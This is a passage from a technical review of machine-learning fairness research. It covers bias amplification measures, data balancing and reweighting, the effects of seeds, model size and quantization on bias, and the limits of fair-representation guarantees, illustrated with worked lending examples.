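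Wang and colleagues explain the result with the example of children in cooking scenes. In a hypothetical dataset, the cooking photographs show men and women equally often, and so do the other photographs. Children appear in many of the cooking photographs, so the model learns to treat a child as evidence of cooking. Among 500 photographs of women who are not cooking and 500 of men who are not cooking, children might appear in 200 of the women's and 50 of the men's. If the model wrongly predicts cooking in one in five of those photographs with children, it makes 40 such mistakes about women and 10 about men. Balancing the dataset on children would require labels for them.

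A different training method reduced amplification more than balancing the data did. Wang and colleagues trained the model against a critic that predicted gender from the model's internal representation, and penalized the model when the critic was right. This cut amplification on the original COCO data from 9.9 points to 4.6. Using the method with balanced data cut amplification to 2.5, but the balanced set was much smaller, and the model's accuracy (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) was 39 instead of 53.

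Researchers can also miss patterns when they examine labels one at a time. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) note that "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men in imSitu, but the two together appear more often with women, who tend to be unloading laundry or dishes. To isolate the problem, they divided images of handwritten digits into two groups and added white pixels to the corners. Each pixel appeared equally often in both groups, because images with only one of the top-left and bottom-left pixels offset an imbalance in the images with both, 80% of which belonged to one group. In the trained model's predictions, that 80% rose to 92%, but measures that considered one pixel at a time showed no amplification.

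Their results on real photographs are harder to interpret. After they oversampled to balance each label individually, how strongly combinations of labels were associated with each group changed by an average of 21.9 points in COCO and 9.4 in imSitu, ignoring the direction of each change. With signs included, the averages were −16.3 and −2.4, so on the whole the models weakened these associations. The experiment shows that balancing labels individually leaves combinations uncontrolled, but it does not show that models usually strengthen the associations.

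Balancing every combination is probably impossible, as Zhao and colleagues say. The 52 COCO objects in their study already form 1,326 pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. In a separate test of remedies, oversampling on single labels barely lowered their measure, from 14.5 to 14.0 in COCO and from 37.5 to 35.8 in imSitu.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, looked for unlabelled cues more directly. They selected 6,156 COCO photographs in which each of 12 objects appeared equally often with men and women, and trained models to predict both the objects and the person's gender. As they hid more of the person in successive versions of the dataset, a ViT model relied more on unlabelled objects such as skis and ski poles to predict gender. The share of its gender prediction that came from outside the person rose from 46% to 49%. Some rise is expected when the person is hidden,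 but 46% is already high for photographs in which the person is fully visible.

Two older measures of amplification stayed at zero throughout because they compare labelled objects with gender and treat a balanced dataset as having no bias to amplify. The new measure, DPA, rose from 0.02 to 0.10. It compares how well an attacker can guess the model's gender predictions from the object labels with how well it can guess the true genders. However, Tokas and colleagues note that if an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, DPA would count the data as biased because there are more men, even though the hiring rates are equal.

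### Why the causes matter

Joint balancing by reweighting gives each person the weight

P(Y) × P(G) / P(Y, G).

A dataset might have two groups of 500 people, with 400 positive labels in the first group and 100 in the second. In the first group, each person with a positive label gets a weight of 0.625 and each person with a negative label gets 2.5, so each label counts as 250 people. The weights are swapped in the second group.

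Balancing only the labels can make the groups' shares of a dataset less equal. Suppose a dataset has 1,200 people, half of them in group A. All 300 people with positive labels are in A, as are 300 of the 900 with negative labels. Giving positives and negatives equal total weight raises A's share of the weight from half to two thirds.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines when joint balancing produces a model that ignores the group. It describes each task with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It also divides the model's input into parts that relate only to the label, parts that relate only to the group, and entangled parts that relate to both. In wildlife photographs, for example, the animal relates to the label, the snowy background relates to the setting, which plays the role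 of the group, and fur colour may depend on both. A fair and robust model would use only the parts that relate to the label alone.

They tested four graphs.

Balancing the data worked very well in a task where the link between group and label was coincidental. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. A strip of noise across the top of each image was red or blue, and its colour stood in for the group. The strip was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The digit determined the shape on the page, the group determined the colour, and only a hidden common cause linked the digit and the group. Balancing cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.539 to 0.018, and a probe of the model's internal representation could no longer recover the colour. In balanced data, the colour carries no information about the digit, so it doesn't help the model predict the label.

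The second task was to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful. Unlike in the first task, the text influences the label, which is the readers' verdict. The researchers marked the group by adding one of two meaningless endings to common words. Joint balancing cut the gap to 0.060, from 0.542 when only the labels were balanced. But the jointly balanced model was not as accurate as possible, because balancing also distorted the relationship between text and group.

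The researchers returned to the digits and added a second confounder, a green cross on the left or right whose position was correlated with the digit. Balancing digit and colour left that correlation in place, so the model could still use the cross. The children in the cooking photographs created the same problem.

**Entangled features.** In the last task, the strip was one colour if either the digit or the group was 1, and the other colour if both were 0. Balancing failed badly, with a gap of 0.554.

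The table gives results on test data in which group and label were unrelated.

| Graph and training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidental link, unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.539 |
| Coincidental link, jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.018 |
| Features cause label, labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.542 |
| Features cause label, jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.060 |
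| Second confounder, jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.094 |
| Entangled features, jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.554 |

Overall accuracy can be 67.2% while worst-group accuracy is zero only if "group" here means a combination of digit class and colour group. The zero also reflects a change between training and testing, because colour no longer depended on the digit in the test images. The entangled model was 90% accurate on data like its training set.

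An example in the appendix shows that entanglement causes unfairness even without such a change. Let label and group be two independent coin tosses, and let the only feature be 1 if either is 1. The dataset is balanced. When the feature is 1, the label is positive two times in three, and when it is 0, the label is always negative, so the best model predicts a positive label whenever the feature is 1. Everyone in group 1 has a feature of 1 and therefore gets a positive prediction. In group 0, the feature always equals the label, so every prediction is correct. The false positive rate is 100% for group 1 and 0% for group 0.

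The lending example has the same structure, since having a regular salary depends on both creditworthiness and group. In that example, unequal predictability and entanglement describe the same problem. Unlike the lending data, the digit images also contain a clean signal, the shape of the digit, which a better training method could use alone.

Schrouff and colleagues give conditions under which balancing is enough. Among people with the same label, the label-related features must not depend on the group. Among people in the same group, the remaining features must be unrelated to the label and to the label-related features. The trained model must also come close to the best predictor based on the label-related features, which balancing cannot ensure. Checking these conditions requires some knowledge of how the data arose, because balanced datasets have the same proportions of groups and labels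 whether or not they meet the conditions.

### How balancing can spoil a later fix

A natural response to a remaining gap is to add regularization, a penalty during training for predictions that depend on the group. In the review task, that works better without balancing. An invented example shows why. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 reviews, and half the reviews in each are well written. Some hidden factor makes readers kinder to group 1:

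| | Group 1, helpful | Group 1, not helpful | Group 0, helpful | Group 0, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Badly written | 250 | 250 | 50 | 450 |

Before balancing, writing quality is unrelated to group, so a penalty that forces the average prediction to be equal across groups does not affect a model that judges reviews by their writing. Joint balancing then gives helpful and unhelpful reviews equal weight within each group. This reduces the weight of helpful reviews, many of them well written, in group 1 and increases it in group 0. Well-written reviews now make up 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, so the same penalty discourages the model from using writing quality.

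The Amazon experiment showed this effect. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy stable across test sets with different links between group and label. On balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalty strengths.

Regularization can also undo the benefit of balancing. With the green cross, a penalty reduced the worst group's accuracy to chance level, probably because it pushed the model to rely on the cross alone. With entangled colours, the penalty greatly improved the worst group's accuracy. Combining the two fixes can therefore help or harm, depending on the graph. Schrouff and colleagues recommend regularization without balancing for tasks like the reviews, regularization for entangled data, and methods that handle several factors at once when there is another confounder.

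Few developers have a causal graph for their data, but experiments can help narrow down why a model remains unfair after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues trained models to detect blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which half the women and about 7% of the men are blond. Balancing the data cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.243 to 0.125 and raised the worst group's accuracy from 31% to 67%. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet reduced the gap only slightly more, to 0.111, so a poor representation was probably not the main problem. Training on the original data with a penalty reduced the gap to 0.001, but the worst group's accuracy fell to 15%. The researchers took this as a sign of another confounder.

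### When balancing is worth doing

Balancing is still a reasonable first attempt despite these failures. It helped a great deal in CelebA, as gender balancing did in AffectNet. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a larger effect on the Adult data, where balancing each training batch consistently reduced the demographic parity gap on test data by an order of magnitude across several methods.

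*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains how imbalance itself can create a gap. The model it studies does not use the group as an input, so it applies the same rule to everyone. If B has few positive examples, the other examples largely determine where the model draws its boundary, and some of B's positives can fall on the wrong side.

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. Suppose also that some applicants have features that give them a 35% chance of repaying, and that everyone with those features who would repay comes from B. Adding creditworthy people from B to the training data until the groups' base rates match multiplies these applicants' odds of repaying in that data by 2.25, the ratio of A's odds to B's. Their chance in the data rises to about 55%, so the model starts to approve them, and B's true positive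 rate goes up. But their chance in the real population is still 35%, so most of these approvals are mistakes. The paper's guarantee about errors under full balancing applies only to the balanced population, where most of the same approvals look correct.

Ma and colleagues prove that adding synthetic examples until all four combinations of group and label are the size of the largest reduces the gap in true positive rates under certain conditions, including that B is overrepresented among the positives just below the boundary. As the data grow and the synthetic examples become more realistic, the gap approaches that of a model trained on a perfectly balanced population. That gap need not be zero. It is 30 points in the lending example, which is already balanced.

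Exact balance is not always the best choice, so the proposed ACASA procedure searches for how many synthetic examples to add to each combination. It trains models on different mixes and tests them on real data held back from training. Among the mixes that keep accuracy high enough, it picks the one with the smallest estimated gap in true positive rates.

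## What does the training process add?

Changing the mix of examples, as ACASA does, is only one way to change a model's fairness. A developer also chooses how large the model is, how long to train it and how strongly to penalize complexity, and training also involves some randomness. To see how these factors affect fairness, researchers keep the data fixed and vary the training.

### How to measure amplification

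Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a measure of bias amplification that later studies have adopted. For each group g and label y, it starts with the difference between how often the model predicts the label and how often the label occurs:

Δ(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g) − P(Y = y | G = g).

This difference keeps its sign if the data link the label with the group, meaning that P(G = g, Y = y) is greater than P(G = g) × P(Y = y). Otherwise the sign flips. The measure is the average of these signed differences over all combinations of group and label. The model amplifies the bias in the data if the average is positive and dampens it if the average is negative.

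In Wang and Russakovsky's example, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a set of photographs are painting. Suppose a model predicts painting for 34 of the women and 8 of the men. The rate rises from 75% to 85% for women and falls from 25% to 20% for men. The four signed differences are 0.10 and 0.10 for women and 0.05 and 0.05 for men. Amplification is their average, 0.075, which is half the 15-point increase in the gap between women and men.

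The measure is directional because it captures only how a person's group affects the predicted label. A separate version captures how the label affects the predicted group. Under an earlier measure that mixed the two effects, one image model appeared to exaggerate the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model actually predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The apparent exaggeration arose because it predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. Much of the apparent amplification also came from the cut-off for predicting "man". Moving the cut-off until the model predicted men as often as they appeared reduced the earlier measure from 0.040 to 0.001, without retraining.

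With yes-or-no labels, amplification depends on how errors balance out within each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Y = 1 | G = g) = FP_g − FN_g,

where FP_g and FN_g are the shares of the whole group that the model wrongly marks positive and wrongly marks negative. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English language learners' work, defines amplification as the gap in predictions minus the gap in the data. It shows that amplification arises when undeserved high scores go mostly to other students and undeserved low scores go mostly to the learners.

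Such measures do not detect errors that cancel out. The careless lender, who approves both groups at the same rate, shows no amplification. For COMPAS, a real risk score, Wang and Russakovsky found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off, but a large gap in false positive rates at every realistic one. They warn against treating a lack of amplification as evidence that a risk score is fair.

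### Groups made by inverting images

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used the directional measure in experiments where they controlled the link between group and label. They randomly labelled half of the classes in standard collections of small images as positive and the other half as negative. They then created two groups by inverting some images, as in a photographic negative. They inverted positive images at a rate of ½ − ε and negative ones at a rate of ½ + ε. When ε is 0, inversion reveals nothing about the label, and when ε is ½, it reveals the label completely. For most settings they trained 20 models, each with a different random choice of positive classes.

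The models amplified bias at every intermediate value of ε. The amount of amplification varied with a model's capacity, its ability to fit complicated patterns. It was high for low-capacity models, lower in the middle, and higher again for high-capacity ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a low-capacity model relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here is inversion, while a high-capacity model can recognize both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident.

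Tuning a model for accuracy does not necessarily minimize amplification. Weight decay limits a model's capacity by penalizing large parameter values. Accuracy was best at a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Making the models deeper or wider kept improving accuracy even after amplification had started to rise.

Amplification also changed greatly during training. It was strongest early, when models were already accurate on images whose group matched the usual label but did badly on the rest. It then declined as the models learned to recognize the objects, rising slightly whenever the researchers reduced the training step size. Stopping very early would have made these models worse, although stopping early made one of the Pythia language models fairer.

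To test whether ease of recognition was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that models predicted inversion and the object defined the group. Early in training, bias was now weaker in the predictions than in the data. In another test, they blended a picture showing the class with a picture showing the group. Models dampened bias when the group picture was faint, and amplified it only when the group picture was more visible than the class picture. Developers usually cannot control how easy a group is to recognize. Even measuring it may require training a model to predict a sensitive attribute, which many developers would rather avoid.

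Hall and colleagues found no amplification when ε was 0. This result doesn't rule out unfair models trained on balanced data, because the groups in their experiment didn't differ in any way that mattered for the task. They chose which images to invert at random, so both groups contained the same kinds of objects and were about equally easy to classify, and no hidden feature linked group with label. In the lending example, by contrast, a regular salary predicts repayment much less well for B than for A.

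The measure would also have missed any problem. In exactly balanced data, each label is equally common in every group, so the measure gives all the differences the same sign. Any fall in a group's positive predictions then cancels the equal rise in its negative predictions, and the total is zero whatever the model does. The lending model scores zero despite its 15-point gap in approvals.

Later work has found that architecture affects bias in image generators too. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained generators of different depths on celebrity photographs, 58% of which showed women. A shallow model roughly reproduced that share, while deeper ones exaggerated it. The paper attributes this to the more abstract representations in deeper models, not to their number of parameters. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the sampling procedure, which turns random noise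 into an image, can alter a generator's bias even after training is finished.

### One model for both groups, or one for each

Another way to isolate the effect of training is to compare a shared model with separate models for each group. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define amplification as

(gap in error between groups under the shared model) / (gap in error when each group has its own model).

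If separate models have errors of 0.10 for group A and 0.14 for group B, the gap between the groups is 0.04. If a shared model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17, the gap is 0.08, and the ratio of the shared gap to the separate gap is 0.08 / 0.04 = 2. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

In the lending example, the ratio is exactly 1 because separate models would learn the same rule as the shared model and have the same 15-point gap in error. A claim about amplification is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure. This lender amplifies bias by 15 points when amplification is measured as the gap in approvals minus the gap in labels, but not at all by either of the other two measures.

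Subramonian and colleagues work out this ratio mathematically for a simplified neural network. Each group has normally distributed features, its own linear relationship between features and label, and its own amount of random noise in the labels. The model is a form of ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients:

(1/n) ‖XSη − Y‖² + λ‖η‖².

X holds the features of n people, Y holds their labels, and η holds the m parameters to learn. S is a fixed random matrix that connects the parameters to the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing m simulates changing the size of a network.

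The main result is a formula for each group's expected error when the numbers of people, features and parameters are all large. For group s, it has the form

error_s = B_s + c_s1 σ₁² + c_s2 σ₂²,

where B_s is systematic error and σ₁² and σ₂² are the amounts of label noise in the two groups. One can calculate B_s and the constants c from the group sizes, the features, the model size and the penalty, without training anything. Noise in one group's labels contributes to errors for the other group as well.

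The theory predicts that a shared model can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size and no features are misleading. In the simulations that confirmed this, the groups differed in how much their features varied and in how those features related to the label. With three features for every four examples, models generally amplified bias if they had more parameters than examples and dampened it if they had fewer. A strong penalty or a short training run kept the ratio near 1.

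Training one model on all groups can also narrow the gap in error between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones wrong labels in the training data. Networks trained separately on each colour differed widely in error, but a single network trained on both did about equally well on each, because it could learn from the cleaner red labels.

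The ratio ignores the overall size of the errors, so a shared model with errors of 0.30 and 0.31 would count as an improvement on the separate models with errors of 0.10 and 0.14. The theory also uses a simplified, linear network, so it may not cover some causes of amplification in real networks, which are nonlinear.

### Same data, different seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. Wang and Russakovsky trained three image architectures five times each. The architectures ranked consistently by accuracy, but their ranges of bias amplification overlapped too much to show which was fairest.

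Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of this variation. They trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census data, then repeated this while varying only the starting parameters or only the order of the training examples. Overall accuracy was stable, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely when the order changed and much less when only the starting parameters changed.

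Fairness even changed sharply from one pass through the data to the next, because the most recent examples had the most influence on the model. Predictions for under-represented groups were less certain, so small changes in the model flipped them more often. Ganesh and colleagues improved fairness by choosing the order of examples for a single pass, with little effect on accuracy. A dishonest developer could use the same method to control the fairness gap between groups.

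The effect also appears in much larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech recognition model six times, using the same 460 hours of speech but a different random seed each time. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On recordings of Black speakers from another dataset, the error rates differed by up to 4.68 points.

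The researchers then varied both the seed and how coarsely the model represented sound. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, and coarseness for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, coarseness accounted for around 90%. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered less but still had some effect. These results come from one family of models and only a few seeds.

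*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that differences between random seeds were small compared with differences between training methods on all but one dataset. That dataset had only 400 test records, with between 38 and 151 positive cases in one group, so a few changed predictions could move its scores a lot.

Developers can use this variation, because some equally accurate models are fairer than others. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) retrained models on different small samples of several datasets. In many cases the gap in selection rates varied much more than accuracy did, which suggests that retraining alone can find a less discriminatory model. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) calculates that a model chosen only for accuracy is very unlikely to be among the fairest of the equally accurate ones. But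 the calculation covers every possible way of assigning predictions to people, including many that no real training method would produce. In the paper's own tests, picking the fairest of many random models gave mixed results.

### When reweighting wears off

Joint balancing by reweighting assumes that examples with larger weights have more influence on the trained model. This assumption can fail for large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but by the end, for most of the weights, the models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

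Weights matter when a model has to make mistakes somewhere, because they determine which mistakes cost most. A large network can fit every training example, so there is no trade-off to settle. The mathematics of common training methods makes this more precise. Once an example is well on the correct side of the boundary, its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the model favours the right answer. Giving the example a weight w turns this into

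w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 10, or about 2.3. Margins keep growing as training continues, so a reduction that is large when margins are around 2 becomes trivial when they are around 200. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect fades.

This also explains why a penalty on large parameters, which keeps margins small, restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network, in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* If the loss shrinks as a power of m instead of exponentially, a weight increases the required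 margin by a constant factor, and this increase does not fade.

Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, not demographic groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the case that matters for joint balancing. They trained networks of different sizes to detect blond hair in CelebA, giving each combination of hair colour and gender equal total weight. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst combination. The largest networks made no mistakes on the training data, but their error rate on the worst combination in the test data was above 60%, even though their average accuracy was better than the smallest network's. In a similar task with birds and backgrounds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

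Sagawa and colleagues explain that a large network can use gender as a shortcut for most people and memorize the few blond men. The small network cannot memorize them, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that interfering with certain critical neurons in large networks greatly reduced accuracy for minority groups but hardly affected it for majority groups.

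For the large networks, discarding examples from the larger groups worked much better than reweighting. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. When the groups are the same size, the network no longer has just a few exceptions to memorize. Two methods that give the groups equal weight can therefore produce very different models.

More recent evidence supports the finding that the effect of importance weights fades during training, but narrows its scope. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment and found that the effect had disappeared after about 230 passes through the data. However, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites work in which reweighting and resampling performed similarly on common benchmarks.

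Many developers now keep most of a large network fixed and retrain only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that reweighting still works there but often needs to be stronger. If p is the share of the rarer class and δ is the number of parameters per example, the weight that equalizes errors between the two classes is

(1 − p)/p + [(1 − p)/p − 1] × δ/(2p − δ).

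When the minority group makes up 20% of the data (p = 0.2), the usual weight on its examples is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the model also has one parameter for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the formula gives a weight of 7. When δ is more than 2p, no weight can equalize the two groups' errors. The exact formula assumes normally distributed data and squared error, but experiments on photographs showed the same trend. In this setting, reweighting worked better than discarding data, which leaves the model with too few examples.

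This fading does not occur in simple models. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examined logistic regression with group membership as an input. In this model, joint balancing shifts each group's predicted log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from the level that matches the group's own base rate towards the level that matches the overall base rate. The overall base rate is closer to the larger group's, so the smaller group's predictions shift more. For the group with the higher base rate, the shift was −0.26 when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority, so the model missed more of that group's actual positives.

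### Compressing a finished model

Developers often compress a language model after training so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The usual method is quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision, for example in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of test questions. Even where overall bias scores did not change significantly, 13–14% of answers changed on two multiple-choice tests and 21% on a test of longer conversations. The overall score can stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out, for example when seven answers in a hundred become biased and seven others stop being biased.

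The changes did not affect all groups equally. Averaged over the quantized versions of one model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while biased answers about men rose by 7%. Answers the original model gave with low confidence were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than those it gave with high confidence. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Compression to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of bias scores, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods, so Hua and colleagues recommend 8 bits where possible.

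That advice will not suit every model. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a LLaMA model's gap in positive outcomes between groups was 6.1 before compression, 0.2 after compression to 4 bits, and 13.8 after compression to 8 bits by the same method. Results also depend on the type of test. On another task, stronger compression consistently made the models' written answers less fair, but measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to answers changed by less than 2%.

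A compressed model can also seem fairer because it answers fewer questions. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) used questions that offer "unknown" as an answer, which is only sometimes correct. Of 50 compressed models, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the originals, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16, while accuracy stayed at about 43%. Most of the effects also depended on the wording of the instructions, since only 14 of the 50 models changed in the same direction under all five versions tested.

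## When does a guarantee made on the data survive training?

Model size, penalties, random seeds and compression can change a model's fairness even when the data stay the same. A guarantee made on the data survives training only if it covers every model anyone could build on those data. Such a guarantee exists for demographic parity, but it depends on the features, so balancing the labels and group shares does not generally provide it.

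Researchers have tried to secure this guarantee with fair representations, which are versions of the data altered to reveal little about which group a person belongs to. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes how this could work in lending. A credit bureau prepares the altered data, a bank trains its models on them, and a government regulator checks the bureau's guarantee. The regulator then doesn't need to trust the bank or inspect its models.

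### Features that reveal nothing about group

Suppose that the features X are independent of group, so that every combination of feature values is equally common in A and in B. Let h(x) be the probability that a model approves someone with features x, which for most models is either 0 or 1. The approval rate for A is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Σ h(x) P(X = x | G = A),

where the sum runs over all combinations of feature values. By assumption, P(X = x | G = A) equals P(X = x | G = B) for every x. Swapping one for the other turns the sum into B's approval rate, so the two rates are equal.

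The proof uses only the fact that the model's decisions depend on X alone, so it covers every architecture, seed and set of training labels, even if the model's designer wanted to discriminate. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) and *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (Farokhi, 2021) both give versions of the proof. It requires that the model not receive the group as an extra input and that it be used on the population in which the independence holds.

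Real features are rarely independent of group, but an approximate version of the result needs only a measure of how far they are from it. The total variation distance between the groups' features is

TV = ½ Σ |P(X = x | G = A) − P(X = x | G = B)|.

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The gap between the approval rates is

Σ h(x) [P(X = x | G = A) − P(X = x | G = B)].

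The model that favours A most approves everyone whose features are more common in A and refuses everyone else. The gap is then the sum of the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences are equal in total size, and each set makes up half of the total absolute difference. The largest possible gap is therefore exactly TV. Farokhi's bound is twice as large because the proof adds the sizes of both the positive and negative differences.

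In the example of 500 borrowers from each group, 50% of A and 35% of B draw a regular salary. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, which equals the model's gap in approvals. This is the largest gap that the feature allows, even though the lender wanted only accuracy.

The bound is a worst case, so it can be a poor forecast of a model's actual gap. If the lender also obtains tax records that show exactly who will repay, the most accurate model now approves half of each group, and its gap is zero. But the distance between the groups' features is still 0.15, because another lender could ignore the tax records and approve people by salary. Adding information can never reduce this distance, even when it makes the model fairer.

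### Predicting group from the features

With many features, almost everyone has a unique combination of values, so calculating the distance from simple counts would give a result close to 1. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a more practical test: train a model to predict people's group from their features, and measure its balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates in the two groups. Always guessing the larger group then gives an error rate of 50%, however large that group is.

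Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the lowest possible balanced error rate is (1 − TV)/2. In the lending example, the best strategy is to guess A for people with a salary and B for the rest. This strategy is wrong for 50% of A and 35% of B, an average of 42.5%, which matches the formula. McNamara and colleagues state the bound in terms of this error rate: no decision based on the features can have a gap larger than 1 − 2 × (lowest balanced error rate).

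Feldman and colleagues designed their test for the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model selects a share β of the disadvantaged group. If it breaks the rule, it selects more than 1.25β of the other group, so the gap is more than β/4. Anyone could then use the model's own decisions to guess people's group, with a balanced error rate below

½ − β/8.

If no predictor can do that well, no model with this selection rate can break the rule. In the lending example, β is 0.35 and the threshold is 45.6%. The best predictor has an error rate of 42.5%, which is below the threshold, so the data fail the test. This result is correct, because B's approval rate is only 70% of A's.

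The test does not work for very selective decisions. Suppose 1% of A and nobody in B once belonged to a certain club, and the groups are otherwise identical. The lowest balanced error rate for predicting group is then 49.5%, while guessing gives 50%. An employer who hires all the former members and no one else hires nobody from B, yet the two selection rates differ by only one percentage point. As McNamara and colleagues point out, making group hard to predict limits the difference between selection rates but not their ratio.

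The test also depends on the predictor, because a failed attempt to predict group may just mean that the predictor was weak. *Fair Representation* (2021), by Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, includes a representation of face photographs that was designed to hide gender. A simple nearest-neighbour method predicted gender from it with 64.3% balanced accuracy, while a support vector machine, a stronger classifier, reached 75.7%. The first result shows that some model could have a gap of at least 0.29, and the second raises that minimum to 0.51. Such results give no upper limit on the gap unless the predictor is known to be close to the best possible.

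### Repairing the features, and what it costs

If the data fail, Feldman and colleagues repair them by giving each feature the same distribution in every group while keeping people's ranks within their group. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550, while men's average 400 and vary less. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high within their groups, so both get a repaired score of 625. Repairing a new applicant's data requires knowing the applicant's group, which a lender may not be allowed to use.

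Repairing the data can reduce a model's accuracy slightly or severely. On the Adult income data, full repair by gender lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

Some loss is unavoidable when base rates differ, as Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show. If 60% of a group would repay and a model approves 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Now let the base rates be p_A and p_B, and let the model approve the same share q of both groups. The two error rates add up to at least

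|p_A − q| + |p_B − q| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

If two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, their error rates under demographic parity must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This holds for any method of achieving parity, including fair representations.

### When different people apply

The guarantee applies only to the population whose features have been checked. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer must accept some people in one group and reject some people in the other. In a population made up of these two sets of people in equal numbers, the classifier selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its demographic parity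 gap is 1.

For the lender, this would be a population of salaried people from A and unsalaried people from B. A fair representation does not help, because it is fixed before the new applicants arrive. The only exception is a representation that makes everyone look the same, which would be useless for prediction.

Lechner and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because applicants differ between university programmes, bank branches and years. One of their examples is less convincing. It compares a dataset of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Demographic parity compares rates within each group, so a change in group sizes alone does not affect it. The guarantee fails when the mix of people within a group changes.

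Their proof also allows the population to change without limit. If the features of group A shift by a total variation distance of d_A, and those of B by d_B, each group's approval rate can change by no more than that distance. The gap is therefore at most

TV + d_A + d_B.

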